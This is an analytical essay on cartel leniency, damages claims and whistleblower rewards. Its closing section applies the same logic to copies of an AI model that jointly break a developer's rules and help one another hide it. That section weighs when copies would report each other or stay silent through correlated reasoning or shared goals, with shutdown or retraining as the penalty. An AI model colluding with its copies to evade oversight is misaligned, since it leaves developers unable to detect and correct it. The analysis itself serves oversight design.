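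| What the firm did | Firms | Share of the 510 |
|---|---|---|
| Received fines for more than one cartel | 89 | 17% |
| Started a cartel after an investigation of another | 10 | 2% |
| Started a cartel after a fine for another | 5 | 1% |

American data for 1961 to 2013 show a similar gap, with 113 firms in the widest group and 14 in the middle one.

The same gap explains much of a dispute among researchers. The economist John Connor counted 389 repeat offenders worldwide between 1990 and 2009, or 18.4 percent of the firms in his sample. Werden, Hammond and Barnett (2011), one of whom was the former head of criminal enforcement at the Antitrust Division, disputed his definition and said that the United States had fined no repeat offender since 1999. The two sides also treat merged firms differently.

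The strictest definition would exclude Roche, which kept running the vitamins cartel after its guilty plea over citric acid, because it had joined the vitamins cartel before the plea. The strict count also misses any later cartel that authorities have not yet found. The wide count includes too much, since it would count a firm that ran three cartels at once and then stopped for good.

Marvão also found that firms with more than one cartel were more likely to report and receive immunity in the EU, especially when they reported after the cartel had ended. These firms appeared to receive larger reductions too. She suggests that firms learn the rules, collude repeatedly and then report to reduce their penalties. Akzo Nobel, which fits this description, received seven leniency reductions over nine cartels but only one fine increase for being a repeat offender, according to FREE Policy Brief.

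A firm could also be known as a multiple offender because it searched its files and confessed to every cartel it found. Sumitomo, a Japanese company, took part in seven cartels and reported five of them itself, all in wiring for cars. Larger firms may also take part in more cartels and have better lawyers. The pattern therefore does not show that leniency encouraged these firms to collude.

### Do the usual safeguards work?

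Barring some firms from immunity to prevent abuse can make a cartel safer. In the earlier example where the cartel might survive an investigation, a firm stays silent only if it is at least 91 percent sure that its partner will too. If the rules bar the partner from immunity as a ringleader, the firm no longer has to worry that the partner will confess, so it does better to stay silent. This is consistent with the higher prices that Bigoni and colleagues found when they excluded ringleaders.

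Marx and colleagues warn that cartels might fabricate evidence that some or all members were ringleaders, so that no one could apply for leniency. But Hammond reads the 1993 American policy as excluding only a single leader, so evidence that every member was a ringleader would have disqualified none of them. The United States may also enforce this exclusion loosely, since in Marvão's American data cartel leaders seemed more likely than other members to report and receive immunity.

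Barring repeat offenders from leniency has the same weakness. Greece used to deny leniency to firms with earlier convictions for collusion, which gave firms a reason to accept a conviction in a minor product to protect a more valuable cartel. Heavier fines for repeat offenders are a better safeguard because they make immunity worth more to a firm that already has a conviction.

Cartels can also keep evidence out of their own members' reach. AC Treuhand, a Swiss consulting firm, printed the market shares of a cartel in organic peroxides on colored paper that members could not take off the firm's premises. It also reimbursed their travel expenses to keep the meetings out of company accounts. These precautions did not prevent confessions, and two members obtained the cartel's original agreement from AC Treuhand when they prepared their leniency applications.

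Authorities could also reduce the discounts for later applicants. In the EU, 52 percent of convicted cartel members received leniency, and the average reduction was 45 percent. If that average covers only the firms that received a reduction, and their fines were otherwise typical, leniency cut total fines by about 23 percent. To keep the expected fine the same, the chance of conviction would have to rise by about 30 percent, for example from 10 to 13 percent. Smaller discounts would reduce the increase needed while keeping the first reporter's pardon, but the Commission might lose witnesses it needs.

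Investigations that authorities open themselves are the most important safeguard, because the race to confess depends on them. Suppose leniency cases take up so much staff time that an investigation without a confession succeeds only 10 percent of the time instead of 30 percent. In the example, a firm would then keep quiet if it were at least 59 percent sure that its partner would too, instead of 91 percent. Marx and colleagues conclude that an authority needs staff both to open investigations and to win cases without a confession, since each kind of work makes the other more productive.

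They also recommend investigating the other products of firms that have already colluded, which is the best defense against sacrificial cartels. But a firm that expects a conviction to bring investigators into its other markets has less reason to confess in the first one. Marx and colleagues therefore see an advantage in starting with the less valuable markets, where the authority loses less if a firm stays silent.

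## Do private damages claims discourage confession?

Immunity cancels the authority's fine, but the cartel's customers can still sue the firm that confessed. They can claim the extra amount they paid, or three times that amount in the United States. A suit that follows an authority's finding of infringement is called a follow-on damages claim. Confessing makes these suits more likely because it often leads to the finding they rely on.

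The first firm to report a cartel is the easiest to sue. Lapenta explains that leniency applicants seldom appeal, so the authority's decision becomes final against them while other members are still contesting it. Under joint and several liability, a victim can make any one member pay for the harm done by all. A firm that confessed to escape a fine could therefore be sued first and have to pay all the damages.

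In the two-firm example, damages can deter a firm from reporting. Suppose each firm's customers have lost 15 and always sue after a conviction. Before an investigation, a firm that keeps quiet has a 0.1 chance of paying a fine of 40 and damages of 15, for an expected cost of 5.5. A firm that reports pays no fine but is certain to pay 15 in damages, so it does better to keep quiet. Once an investigation raises the chance of conviction to 0.3, silence has an expected cost of 16.5 and reporting alone is slightly cheaper.

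Damages claims therefore mainly discourage firms that might have reported a cartel no one was investigating. Without such a report, the authority may never learn of the cartel, and the victims may have no case to bring.

### The trucks cartel

In September 2010 the German truck maker MAN told the European Commission that it had been colluding with its competitors since 1997. They had coordinated their prices, the timing of new emission technologies and how to pass on the cost of those technologies. In July 2016 the Commission reached settlements with MAN and four other manufacturers. CMS's *European Commission imposes record fines on truck producers after cartel settlement*, a law firm's summary, lists fines of about €1,009 million for Daimler, €753 million for DAF, €670 million for Volvo/Renault and €495 million for Iveco. MAN paid no fine, avoiding one that the European Commission (2016)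 put at around €1.2 billion, more than any of the others paid.

Customers in many countries then sued over trucks they had bought or leased, some over one truck and others over many. Some joined class actions or assigned their claims to companies that pursue them in bulk. Suits against MAN remain open more than fifteen years after its confession, and new ones may follow, according to the *Report on Expected Developments, Opportunities, and Risks* in its parent company TRATON's 2025 annual report. TRATON believes it has good defenses but warns that it could face substantial liabilities, without giving a total.

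TRATON also owns Scania, which neither applied for leniency nor settled. The Commission fined Scania €880.5 million in 2017, and Scania lost its last appeal in February 2024. Its customers are suing it too, which leaves it in much the same position toward customers as the firm that confessed first.

In 2023 the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal found that the cartel had raised the prices DAF charged Royal Mail and BT by 5 percent. At that rate, customers who bought €24 billion worth of trucks from one manufacturer would have lost €1.2 billion. Spread over the years MAN took part in the cartel, those sales come to about €1.8 billion a year, and a large truck maker can easily sell more than that. Interest would increase the claims, but many buyers never sue, sue too late or have passed the overcharge on to their own customers.

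If another member would have exposed the cartel anyway, MAN almost certainly gained by confessing, because it would otherwise have owed the fine as well as the damages. If the cartel would have stayed secret, MAN may have lost by confessing.

### The American answer

Congress addressed the problem in 2004 with the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act (ACPERA). An immunity holder that helps the plaintiffs owes them only their actual loss on its own sales. The other cartel members still owe triple damages on everyone's sales, minus what the immunity holder has paid. If two firms each caused a loss of 15, the victims can claim 90 in total, of which the immunity holder pays 15 and the other firm can owe as much as 75. The law was temporary until Congress made it permanent in 2020.

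To qualify, the company must tell the plaintiffs everything it knows, hand over relevant documents and make its witnesses available. Lawyers call the benefit uncertain because the judge in the damages suit, not the Justice Department, decides whether this cooperation was satisfactory. The judge may decide only near the end of the case, so the company has to help the people suing it before it knows whether doing so will reduce the damages it owes. The cooperation must also be timely, and in 2013 a federal court in California refused the reduction to a leniency applicant in a case about replacement car lights. Most suits settle before any ruling, so there are few precedents.

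In the example, a firm that is 80 percent sure of satisfying the judge expects to pay 21 on average. It pays 15 if it succeeds and 45, three times the loss on its own sales, if it fails. It could owe even more under joint liability.

### The European answer

In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law did not forbid giving cartel victims access to leniency documents. The case began when Pfleiderer, a German company that had bought from members of a decor paper cartel, asked the German competition authority for its files, including those documents. The court left national judges to weigh the victim's claim against the need to protect leniency programs, case by case. A firm considering confession therefore could not know whether a judge would let victims read its confession years later.

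Austria's law allowed outsiders to see the court's file in a cartel case only if all the parties, including the cartel members, agreed. In *Donau Chemie* (2013) the Court of Justice rejected that rule because it did not let judges weigh the interests for and against disclosure. Companies therefore could not rely on a national law that kept the whole file closed.

The EU's 2014 Damages Directive replaced this weighing with a rule that courts may never order anyone to disclose leniency statements. The rule covers only what a company wrote or said for its application. Courts can still order disclosure of emails and meeting notes that already existed, at any time and even if the authority has copies in its file. Lapenta points out that authorities also have some discretion over what they publish in their decisions, and that business information usually stops being confidential after some years.

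The directive also limits what the immunity holder owes. The holder must compensate its own direct and indirect customers and suppliers, but it owes other victims only what they cannot recover from the rest of the cartel. It therefore risks paying for the whole cartel's harm only if the other members can't pay. MAN can't count on this limit, because the trucks cartel ended in 2011 and the directive does not allow states to apply its substantive rules retroactively.

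The table compares these rules in the two-firm example, assuming that victims always sue and that each firm pays for the loss on its own sales.

| | First reporter pays | Silent firm pays if convicted | Reporting alone is cheaper if the chance of conviction is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damages claims | 0 | 40 | 0% |
| EU rules | 15 | 55 | 27% |
| US triple damages, no relief | 45 | 85 | 53% |
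| US triple damages with ACPERA | 15 | 85 | 18% |
| Single damages, first reporter released | 0 | 55 | 0% |

The reporter pays 15 under both the EU rules and ACPERA, but the American incentive to confess is stronger because a firm that stays silent risks paying more. Brazil adopted a similar approach in 2022, when it introduced double damages for cartel members and exempted leniency applicants from the doubling.

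If victims sue only half the time, the EU threshold falls from 27 to 16 percent. Lapenta describes follow-on claims in the EU as still limited in 2023. But Maria Jaspers, who heads the Commission's cartel enforcement, has called them "more or less given" after a Commission decision, according to an article on Mondaq.

### The case that the two need not conflict

The economists Buccirossi, Marvão and Spagnolo argued in 2020 that damages discourage confession only because the first cartel member to confess has to pay them. They would release that member from damages and leave the others jointly liable for the whole loss. Victims could still recover everything, and members would have another reason to confess first, since only the first would avoid damages.

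In the two-firm example, damages make the cartel less valuable to each firm, because a conviction now costs 55 instead of 40. If the first reporter must still pay its share of the damages, a firm that undercuts its partner is better off not reporting, and it keeps 14.5 of its 20 on average. If the law releases the first reporter from damages, the firm can report and keep all 20.

| | Value of cheating | Lowest δ at which the cartel holds |
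|---|---|---|
| Fines only, no leniency | 16 | 0.69 |
| Fines and immunity, no damages | 20 | 0.78 |
| Fines, damages, and immunity from the fine only | 14.5 | 0.77 |
| Fines, damages, and immunity from both | 20 | 0.86 |

Adding damages of 15 to an ordinary leniency program barely changes deterrence, which goes from 0.78 to 0.77, because the threat of a lawsuit replaces the threat of a confession. If the firm that reports is exempt from damages, cartel members face both threats, and only quite patient firms can sustain a cartel.

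Buccirossi and his co-authors would also give victims full access to the authority's evidence. A first reporter that owes no damages has little to fear from disclosure, and the evidence would increase the damages that the other cartel members expect to pay. Under the Damages Directive, by contrast, the immunity holder still owes damages to its own customers, and victims cannot see the leniency statements. Full disclosure would, however, expose the statements of later applicants, who would remain liable.

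Under the proposal, victims may not be fully compensated if the remaining members are insolvent. Lapenta discusses one suggested remedy, which is to pay victims out of the fines. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already does something similar through its Fair Funds, which distribute penalties to defrauded investors.

Buyers sometimes uncover a cartel themselves and bring a standalone claim, a damages suit that does not depend on an authority's decision. Such suits can encourage confession because they increase the risk of staying silent. In Lapenta's account of work by Knight and Ste. Claire (2019) and Lai (2021), standalone claims help leniency by increasing either detection or deterrence. The effect of follow-on claims, which rely on an authority's decision, depends on whether the law treats the leniency applicant better than the other cartel members.

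In a laboratory experiment by Bodnar and colleagues (2021), groups of three sellers chose whether to fix prices and then whether to report the cartel. When victims could claim damages, leniency applications fell noticeably and cartels became more stable, according to Lapenta, but the fall in applications was not statistically significant. The fall is consistent with the theory, but it is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

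### How far applications fell, and where they recovered

Lapenta reports that leniency applications fell by 65 percent between 2015 and 2021 across the 51 jurisdictions in the OECD's figures, a slightly larger drop than among OECD members alone. Applications fell by 60 percent in Europe, 65 percent in the Asia-Pacific region and 66 percent in Latin America. The pandemic can explain only part of the decline, since average applications in 2019 were already 42 percent below their 2015 level. Of the jurisdictions that had received any applications and reported every year, 82 percent received fewer in 2021 than in 2015.

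The figures count later applicants as well as the first, so they do not show how many separate cartels came to light. In the UK, Type A applications come only from the first firm to report a cartel before any investigation. Mayer Brown's *Swifter and Simpler* (2026) reports that these fell from an average of 21 a year in 2014–16 to eight a year in 2022–24.

Leniency applications to the Commission have recovered. A senior official said in January 2024 that they had risen for the third year in a row, according to Allen & Overy's *Immunity and leniency pipeline continues general decline*. Lapenta also noted signs of recovery in Brazil and Italy. Jaspers has said that Asian companies have begun applying to the Commission again after several years without any applications. In July 2025 the law firm Linklaters wrote that "leniency is back". Worldwide, however, A&O Shearman's *Global immunity and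 leniency activity sees little uptick in 2024* counts only 21 leniency cases decided that year, after 19 in 2023 and 18 in 2022. Decisions come years after applications, so these counts partly reflect the earlier slump.

### Rival explanations for the fall

The timing partly supports the view that damages claims caused the fall. Lapenta looked at nine EU countries that had recently made such claims easier, and in most of them applications declined afterwards. But in some the decline had begun earlier, though firms there may have reacted to the directive before their own country adopted it. In others, applications later rose again. Applications also fell in the United States, which had not changed its damages rules, so damages claims can't be the whole explanation.

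The French competition authority's third study of leniency, published in January 2026, draws on interviews with competition lawyers. According to a summary on Mondaq, applications in France have increased in recent years even though damages suits now weigh more heavily in companies' decisions. Companies still apply mainly because they could receive a large cut in the fine and because a dawn raid has already taken place. The role of dawn raids is consistent with the two-firm example, in which damages of 15 stop firms from reporting before an investigation but not during one. Total applications could therefore be rising while early confessions remain scarce. The lawyers can explain why their clients applied or stayed silent, but not why other companies never consulted a lawyer.

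A worldwide cartel creates a further problem because immunity in one country does not bind another. If a firm has an independent 90 percent chance of being first in each of ten jurisdictions, it has only a 35 percent chance of being first in all ten. In practice, a firm that files everywhere on the same day does better than this, but it must pay lawyers in each place and keep its statements consistent. The EU's summary applications reduce this burden only within the Union.

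Cooperation has also become more burdensome. Investigations take longer, and firms may have to explain complicated information exchanges or pricing software as well as meetings. In a 2014 French survey, lawyers and companies named the administrative burden as the main reason not to apply. But in a 2019–2020 survey by the law firm Covington and the Brussels School of Competition, only 17 percent of practitioners and 13 percent of officials named burden and cooperation duties as the main cause of the decline in applications. The Commission introduced online filing in 2019 and appointed leniency officers to advise applicants in 2022.

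If there were fewer cartels to report, decisions should eventually fall along with applications. Lapenta finds that applications fell proportionally more than decisions, which could mean that authorities were finding more cartels by other means, or only that they were still working through older confessions. The recovery in applications also counts against deterrence as the main explanation, unless cartels have become more common again.

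Lapenta concludes that no single cause is large enough to explain the drop in applications. The evidence seems to support this. Damages probably matter most to companies that no authority is investigating yet, and the total number of applications is weak evidence about those companies.

### Should the first reporter owe nothing?

The British government is considering whether to exempt the first member that reports a cartel from paying damages. *Opt-out collective actions regime review*, the October 2025 submission by the competition authority (CMA) to a government review, proposed full immunity from damages for Type A applicants that keep to their agreements with the authority. The CMA argued that victims' rights risk "becoming abstract" if they stop firms from exposing secret cartels. Under the proposal, a court could withdraw this immunity if victims could not recover their full losses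 from the other members, for instance because all of them were insolvent.

British law has limits like those in the Damages Directive, so an immunity holder there mainly owes damages to its own customers. The remaining exposure may be larger than in most of Europe, because the UK allows opt-out collective actions, in which one representative sues for everyone in a group of buyers except those who opt out. The CMA reports significant growth in these claims since 2015.

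Jaspers has opposed full immunity. According to the Mondaq article, she said it would deprive victims of redress and could "chill the interest" of later applicants, whose evidence the Commission often needs. She thinks the Commission's existing measures and the cases it opens itself give firms enough reason to come forward.

Her objection has some force because the remaining members would have to cover the first reporter's share of the damages. Suppose a cartel has three members, and each member's customers have lost 15. The first reporter's evidence alone gives a 65 percent chance of convicting the others. The next firm to confess gets half off its fine of 40 and makes conviction certain. Under the current rules, the second firm pays 35 if it confesses and expects to pay 35.75 if it fights, so it confesses. If the first reporter owes no damages, the other two split its 15 and each owes 22.5.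 The second firm then pays 42.5 if it confesses and expects to pay 40.6 if it fights, so it fights.

In this example, exempting the first reporter from damages only slightly discourages the second firm from confessing. The second firm confesses if the chance of conviction is above 64 percent under the current rules, or above 68 percent with the exemption. The effect would be larger if the first reporter had the biggest market share, since the other firms would then take on more of its liability. The authority would have to weigh the lost confessions against the cartels it would never hear about if no one confessed first.

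Britain has also made its offer to late applicants less generous. In *Cartels being first to apply for leniency matters more than ever* (2025), the CMA announced that the first firm to apply after an investigation has begun can no longer get immunity in advance, and that its discount is unlikely to exceed 75 percent. Later applicants have lost their automatic protection against bans on serving as company directors. Together with full damages immunity, these rules would greatly increase the advantage of reporting early over waiting. They would also make the CMA more dependent on the first reporter's evidence.

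The government took up the CMA's idea in a consultation published on 17 July 2026. Clifford Chance's *The UK government's proposed competition law reforms* (2026) describes a proposal to give Type A applicants full immunity from damages, which the Competition Appeal Tribunal could set aside where victims would otherwise go uncompensated. Mayer Brown, which advises businesses, supports the idea and wants the immunity also to cover standalone claims and the applicant's directors and employees. The consultation closed on 25 September 2026, and the change would need an act of Parliament.

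Linklaters' *Leniency is back* says that other countries' attempts to shield first reporters from civil liability have had mixed success. A British law would protect companies only in British courts, so a company in MAN's position could still face suits from customers in the rest of Europe. The CMA expects the incentive to work mainly for cartels with a UK focus.

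## Should employees be able to race against their own company?

A company that discovers its own cartel has to weigh a fine and years of damages claims from customers. Employees mostly don't face those claims, but those who fixed the prices can go to prison, and those who only know about the cartel can lose their jobs if they speak up. Because the risks differ, an employee may want to report a cartel that the company would rather keep quiet about.

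In August 2026 a federal jury in Oklahoma City convicted Sioux Erosion Control, its vice president and one of its estimators of rigging bids for publicly funded transport projects. According to Morrison Foerster, four other people had already pleaded guilty in the same investigation. In *Acting Deputy Assistant Attorney General Daniel Glad Delivers Keynote*, from March 2026, Glad said the prison time imposed in the Antitrust Division's cases had risen by more than 1,200 percent in a year. He gave no totals, so the increase may be from a low base.

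### Protection from prison and dismissal

Since 1994, the U.S. Justice Department's Individual Leniency Policy has let people seek leniency without their employer. Cartel participants avoid prosecution if they report the cartel before the Antitrust Division has heard of it from anyone else, tell everything they know and keep cooperating. People who led the cartel or coerced others don't qualify.

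Employees rarely need this policy if their company applies first, because Type A immunity already covers staff who confess and cooperate. The policy matters when the company delays. If a sales manager tells the company's lawyers about a cartel and the board takes two months to decide what to do, a rival may apply first, and the manager can then be prosecuted. If the manager goes to the Division alone, he is safe from prosecution, but the company loses its chance of Type A immunity. A board that understands this has a reason to decide quickly.

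The Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act (CAARA), which became law in December 2020, bars employers from firing, demoting or threatening employees or contractors for reporting a criminal antitrust violation to the federal government or to a supervisor. Victims of retaliation can complain to the Labor Department and win reinstatement and back pay. The act does not protect anyone who planned and initiated the violation, and it does not stop other firms in the industry from refusing to hire a known informant.

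### Why silence gets expensive

Neither law gives employees a reason to speak up if they face no danger of prison and would rather avoid trouble, but a cash reward does. Aubert, Rey and Kovacic (2005) argue in *The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels* that rewards for individuals can do more damage to a cartel than rewards for firms. If the authority offers money to any employee who brings proof, a colluding firm has to pay each employee who holds proof at least as much to stay silent. The authority pays only the first informant, and it pays no one if the cartel never forms.

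In the two-firm example, each firm keeps 6 a period from the cartel after its expected fine. Suppose the authority offers employees a reward of 1, and informed employees stay for only one period, so the firm must pay each of them in full every period. Three informed employees cost the firm 3 a period, half of that 6. The table shows how patient the firms must be for the cartel to hold.

| Informed employees in each firm | Left per period after fines and payments | Lowest δ without leniency for firms | Lowest δ with immunity for the first firm |
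|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.93 | No cartel holds |

With an employee reward of 1, three informed employees and immunity for the first firm to report, the threshold is 0.94. The authority would have to offer that firm a reward of 20 to get the same result without rewarding employees. The employee reward can be smaller because a colluding firm has to match it for every informed employee in every period.

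Immunity for firms makes the reward more effective. A firm that undercuts its partner and reports the cartel itself has no reason to pay its employees, because their evidence is now worthless. It therefore keeps the full 20. Without immunity, a firm that cheats still has to pay its employees to stay silent, so the reward reduces the profit from cheating as well as from collusion.

Firms can buy employees' silence more cheaply when employees stay for years. People who expect to hold fresh evidence next period can always report later, so they will accept a small regular bonus for now. At a δ of 0.9, a reward of 4 costs the firm only about 0.76 a period for each long-serving employee, with a total present value of 4. Three such employees cost 12, which cuts the value of the cartel from about 32 to just under 20. A firm that cheats and reports keeps 20, so the cartel breaks up, which immunity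 alone could not have achieved. Without immunity for firms, the reward would not make cheating any more tempting, because the cheating firm would have to pay its three employees the same 12 at once.

The firm's cost therefore rises with the number of people who know. In *Old Crime, New Code*, Glad pointed out that a cartel run through shared pricing software may be visible to the engineers who built the tool, the managers who sold it to competitors and the compliance staff who reviewed it. Only a handful of executives might know about a traditional cartel.

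Firms can respond by telling fewer people about the cartel. Aubert and colleagues also expect colluding firms to keep informed employees longer than they would otherwise, because they must pay anyone who leaves the full reward at once. A firm might even put off an efficient reorganization to avoid those payments. In their model, this happens only when the reorganization would bring moderate gains, since a firm with more to gain would go ahead. The cost of an inflexible workforce also makes collusion less attractive from the start.

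The model optimistically assumes that the authority can protect informants completely. If reporting brings a reward of 4 but an employee loses 3 in career prospects, the firm has to offer only 1 to match the net gain. Anti-retaliation laws such as CAARA therefore make a given reward more effective. The model also leaves out employees who would keep quiet out of loyalty without being paid.

### Rewards in practice

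South Korea, Hungary and the United Kingdom offered rewards to cartel informants before the United States did, but capped the amounts. South Korea raised its maximum to 3 billion won, about $2 million, in 2012. Hungary introduced a reward of 1 percent of the fine in 2010, up to 50 million forints, or roughly $150,000. The British CMA raised its maximum from £100,000 to £250,000 in 2023. These sums may not make up for a lost career, particularly for a senior manager.

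Aubert and colleagues had a more generous model in mind, the U.S. Civil False Claims Act, which gives people who expose fraud against the government a substantial share of the money recovered. They noted that even a fraction of a large cartel fine could exceed an employee's lifetime salary.

The Justice Department started a whistleblower rewards program on 8 July 2025. According to Linklaters' *The check is in the mail*, no statute allowed the Antitrust Division to pay rewards itself, so it used the Postal Service's existing power to pay them from fines in cases that affect the mail. The department's announcement, *Justice Department's Antitrust Division Announces Whistleblower Rewards Program*, therefore limits rewards to violations that affect the Postal Service, its revenues or its property.

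To qualify for a reward, an informant must volunteer original information that leads to at least $1 million in criminal fines or other recoveries. The reward is normally 15 to 30 percent of the money collected, but payment is at the Division's discretion, according to Crowell & Moring's *Antitrust Division Launches Whistleblower Rewards Program*. On Roche's $500 million vitamins fine, a reward in that range would have been $75 million to $150 million.

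The Division announced its first award, of $1 million, on 29 January 2026, less than seven months after the launch. The award was about 30 percent of a $3.28 million fine on EBLOCK, which runs online auctions of used cars. According to the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment*, EBLOCK had bought a rival platform in November 2020 and did not act immediately to stop a bid-rigging scheme there, which ran until February 2022. Staff at the platform and at another company agreed on the most that either would bid for certain cars. When they resold the cars, their software placed fake bids in the names of real dealers without the dealers' consent. EBLOCK avoided a conviction by agreeing to pay the fine, improve its compliance and cooperate.

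That case involved the mail because someone had mailed documents such as car titles. Glad concluded that the program reaches every industry, because most businesses send invoices, payments or goods by mail. That is the Division's own reading, and Linklaters found the exact scope unclear when the program began.

Aubert and colleagues would give a cartel participant both a reward and full protection from prosecution, but in the United States, Crowell & Moring explains, reporting for a reward brings none of the protections of leniency. The people who know the most about a cartel are usually those who ran it, and they have to worry about prison before money. A participant who needs protection can apply for individual leniency instead. The reward is therefore mainly useful to people like an assistant who booked the meeting rooms or a pricing analyst who saw the emails.

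### Objections to paying informants

Rewards could tempt people to make false accusations. Aubert and colleagues consider firms that exchange information for lawful reasons, one of which might report the exchange as a cartel. They propose penalizing reports that the authority does not confirm, and the same reasoning applies to employees. Suppose the reward is 10, and the authority wrongly treats 10 percent of lawful exchanges as cartels and overlooks 20 percent of real cartels. Any penalty above about 1.1 makes a false report unprofitable on average, and an honest informant still gains on average from reporting as long as the penalty is below 40.

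A suitable penalty exists as long as the two error rates add up to less than 100 percent, which should be true of any authority that does better than guessing. But employees who have seen one odd email don't know the authority's error rates, and even a small penalty could deter them from reporting. The American program instead reduces the temptation by paying only if the case ends in a fine or other recovery of at least $1 million.

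Informants might also wait for the reward to grow. If a cartel's fine rises by $10 million for each year it lasts and the informant gets 20 percent, a report is worth $6 million after three years and $8 million after four. Waiting that extra year is worthwhile if the chance that someone else reports first is below 25 percent. After ten years, another year adds only a tenth to the reward, so the chance has to be below about 9 percent. A well-informed employee with few informed colleagues therefore has some reason to wait early in a cartel's life. A cap removes that reason once the reward reaches it, but it also makes the reward less attractive.

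The Division does not require a cartel to be active when someone reports it, so informants can also wait until it collapses. This rule helps uncover old cartels but does not help the customers who were overcharged in the meantime. Having to wait for payment may also discourage people who would otherwise have come forward early. In October 2026 the Justice Department launched a pilot program for fraud in health care and government benefits, which does not cover cartels. It pays $10,000 to $30,000 soon after prosecutors file charges, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Raises the Stakes*. A payment of that size could help someone who has just lost a job, though it would hardly interest an executive.

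Companies also worry that employees will go to the authorities instead of using internal hotlines. A compliance officer might earn more by hiding violations from the board and reporting them to the government for a reward. Aubert and colleagues would therefore exclude compliance staff from rewards, along with company lawyers, because no company could safely ask its lawyers for advice if they could collect a reward for reporting what they learned. The fraud program restricts rewards for information that officers, lawyers, auditors and compliance staff obtain through their work, with some exceptions, including one for people in certain roles who reported internally 120 days earlier. This exception gives the company time to act and still lets the employee go to the authorities if it does nothing.

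Innocent firms could be harmed too. Aubert and colleagues concede that employees might hunt for evidence when they should be working, and that mutual suspicion could damage cooperation. They also expect some benefits. A colluding firm might invest in new technology partly to look competitive, because not investing could make employees suspicious enough to look for proof.

Another objection is that a witness who stands to collect millions from a conviction is easy to attack in front of a jury. Glad replied that every cooperating witness has something to gain, and that defense lawyers had not complained when their own clients testified in return for leniency. He prefers informants who bring documents or help with wiretaps, so that the case doesn't depend on their word. His comparison is fair, but the failed prosecution of Stolt-Nielsen relied largely on witnesses who were protecting their own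 immunity. The objection therefore applies to leniency too, and rewards increase the need for corroboration.

### Do rewards replace leniency applications or speed them up?

Some cases that would have started with a leniency application will now start with an employee's tip. This isn't necessarily a loss for the authority. In the two-firm example, a case that starts with a leniency application brings in a fine of 40. If it starts with an employee's tip and both firms are convicted, the fines total 80, or 56 after the employee receives a 30 percent reward.

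But one employee usually has less evidence than a company that opens its files and produces all its witnesses. If the tip alone gives a 60 percent chance of convicting both firms, the authority can expect to collect only about 34 after paying the reward, which is less than it would collect from the leniency application. The tip brings in more only if the chance of conviction is above 71 percent. Below that, the authority can still combine the tip with a leniency application, because a company may still qualify under Type B.

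The threat of a tip can also push a company to apply sooner. In the earlier example with American damages, a firm not under investigation had a 10 percent chance of conviction and would report only if that chance rose above 18 percent. Suppose three employees know about the cartel, and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it in a given period. If any report leads to conviction, the firm's chance of conviction rises to about 23 percent, and it does better to confess. Rewards could therefore restore some of the early confessions that damages claims discourage.

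This works only if the firm's managers know about the cartel and take the risk seriously. Jones Day's *Special Delivery* (2026) argues that growing awareness of the program raises the risk of detection and affects whether and when a company should report itself. Glad called the change a new "insider versus company" lane in the race for leniency.

A single self-reporting policy that the Justice Department adopted in March 2026 may also make it easier for companies to respond quickly. It covers all crimes except antitrust offences, which stay under the leniency program. Glad said that a company can now resolve both antitrust and other crimes by coming forward. This matters in cases like EBLOCK's, which involved fraud as well as bid rigging, because leniency for the cartel alone would leave a company open to prosecution for the fake bids.

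Glad reported in March 2026 that tips had surged and that many were credible, but gave no numbers. The number of leniency applications is also secret, so outsiders cannot compare the two. A useful test would be whether companies now seek markers earlier in their internal investigations, and whether more of them apply before the Division hears of the cartel from anyone else.

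## Would copies of an AI model race to report one another?

Whistleblower rewards work because an employee's interests differ from the firm's, but it is less clear that copies of an AI model differ in their interests. A developer can run thousands of copies at once, often as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some may be misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend, and they may help one another hide it. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a group does not necessarily have the properties of its members. A developer may therefore be able to monitor each agent but not the group.

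One possible remedy is for the developer to copy the leniency program and promise that the first instance to report a joint plan will escape the penalty or even receive a reward. The penalty might be shutdown, or retraining that changes what the model pursues. The instance doesn't have to feel fear, as long as it acts to avoid the penalty.

An offer of leniency sets off a race to report only under conditions that cartels usually meet. Each member must care about the penalty, care more about its own losses than about its partners', and doubt that its partners will stay silent. The developer must also have some chance of catching the group without a report.

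### The reporting game between two copies

Suppose a developer is investigating two copies of a model that broke the developer's rules together. As with the two firms under investigation, the penalty is 40 and the chance of conviction is 0.3 if neither reports. Each copy expects to lose 12 if both stay silent, 20 if both report, nothing if it alone reports, and 40 if only the other does. With these numbers, each firm expected to lose less by reporting, whatever the other firm did.

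Two copies run the same trained network, so in the same situation they will often reach the same answer. A copy that knows this may expect the other to match its choice. It then compares only two outcomes, a loss of 12 if both stay silent and a loss of 20 if both report, and stays silent.

This reasoning fails under causal decision theory, which judges each option only by its effects, because one copy's choice has no effect on what its twin decides separately. If x is the chance that the twin reports, the expected penalty is 12 + 28x for silence and 20x for reporting, so reporting lowers it by at least 12 whatever x is. Evidential decision theory supports silence, because under it an agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what its twin will do.

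The two theories disagree about whether an agent should take into account a correlation that its choice does not cause. Defenders of the evidential view can point out that two copies that follow it lose 12 each, while two that follow the causal view lose 20 each. A causal theorist replies that each copy that lost 20 would have lost 40 if it alone had stayed silent.

Even on the evidential view, silence is better only if the twin is very likely to make the same choice. If r is the probability that it does, the expected penalty is 12r + 40(1 − r) for silence and 20r for reporting, so silence has the lower penalty only if r is above five sixths, or about 83 percent. Two instances may have different instructions and histories, and language models usually generate text partly at random, so r could well be lower.

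Even perfectly matched copies would report if the chance of conviction were high enough. It would have to be above 50 percent with two copies and above 90 percent with ten, the same cut-offs as in Harrington's rule for firms.

### When copies share a goal or a penalty

Copies of a misaligned model might all want the same project to succeed and not care which of them is penalized. Suppose a penalty on either copy sets that project back by 40. The expected setback is 24 if both stay silent and 40 if at least one reports. Reporting increases the expected setback if the other copy stays silent and makes no difference if the other copy reports, so neither decision theory favors it and there is no race.

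A copy might also care about its twin's losses, but less than about its own. If it weighs them at less than about 43 percent of its own, reporting is still the better choice whatever the twin does. Between 43 and 100 percent, it does better to match the twin's choice, whether that is to report or to stay silent.

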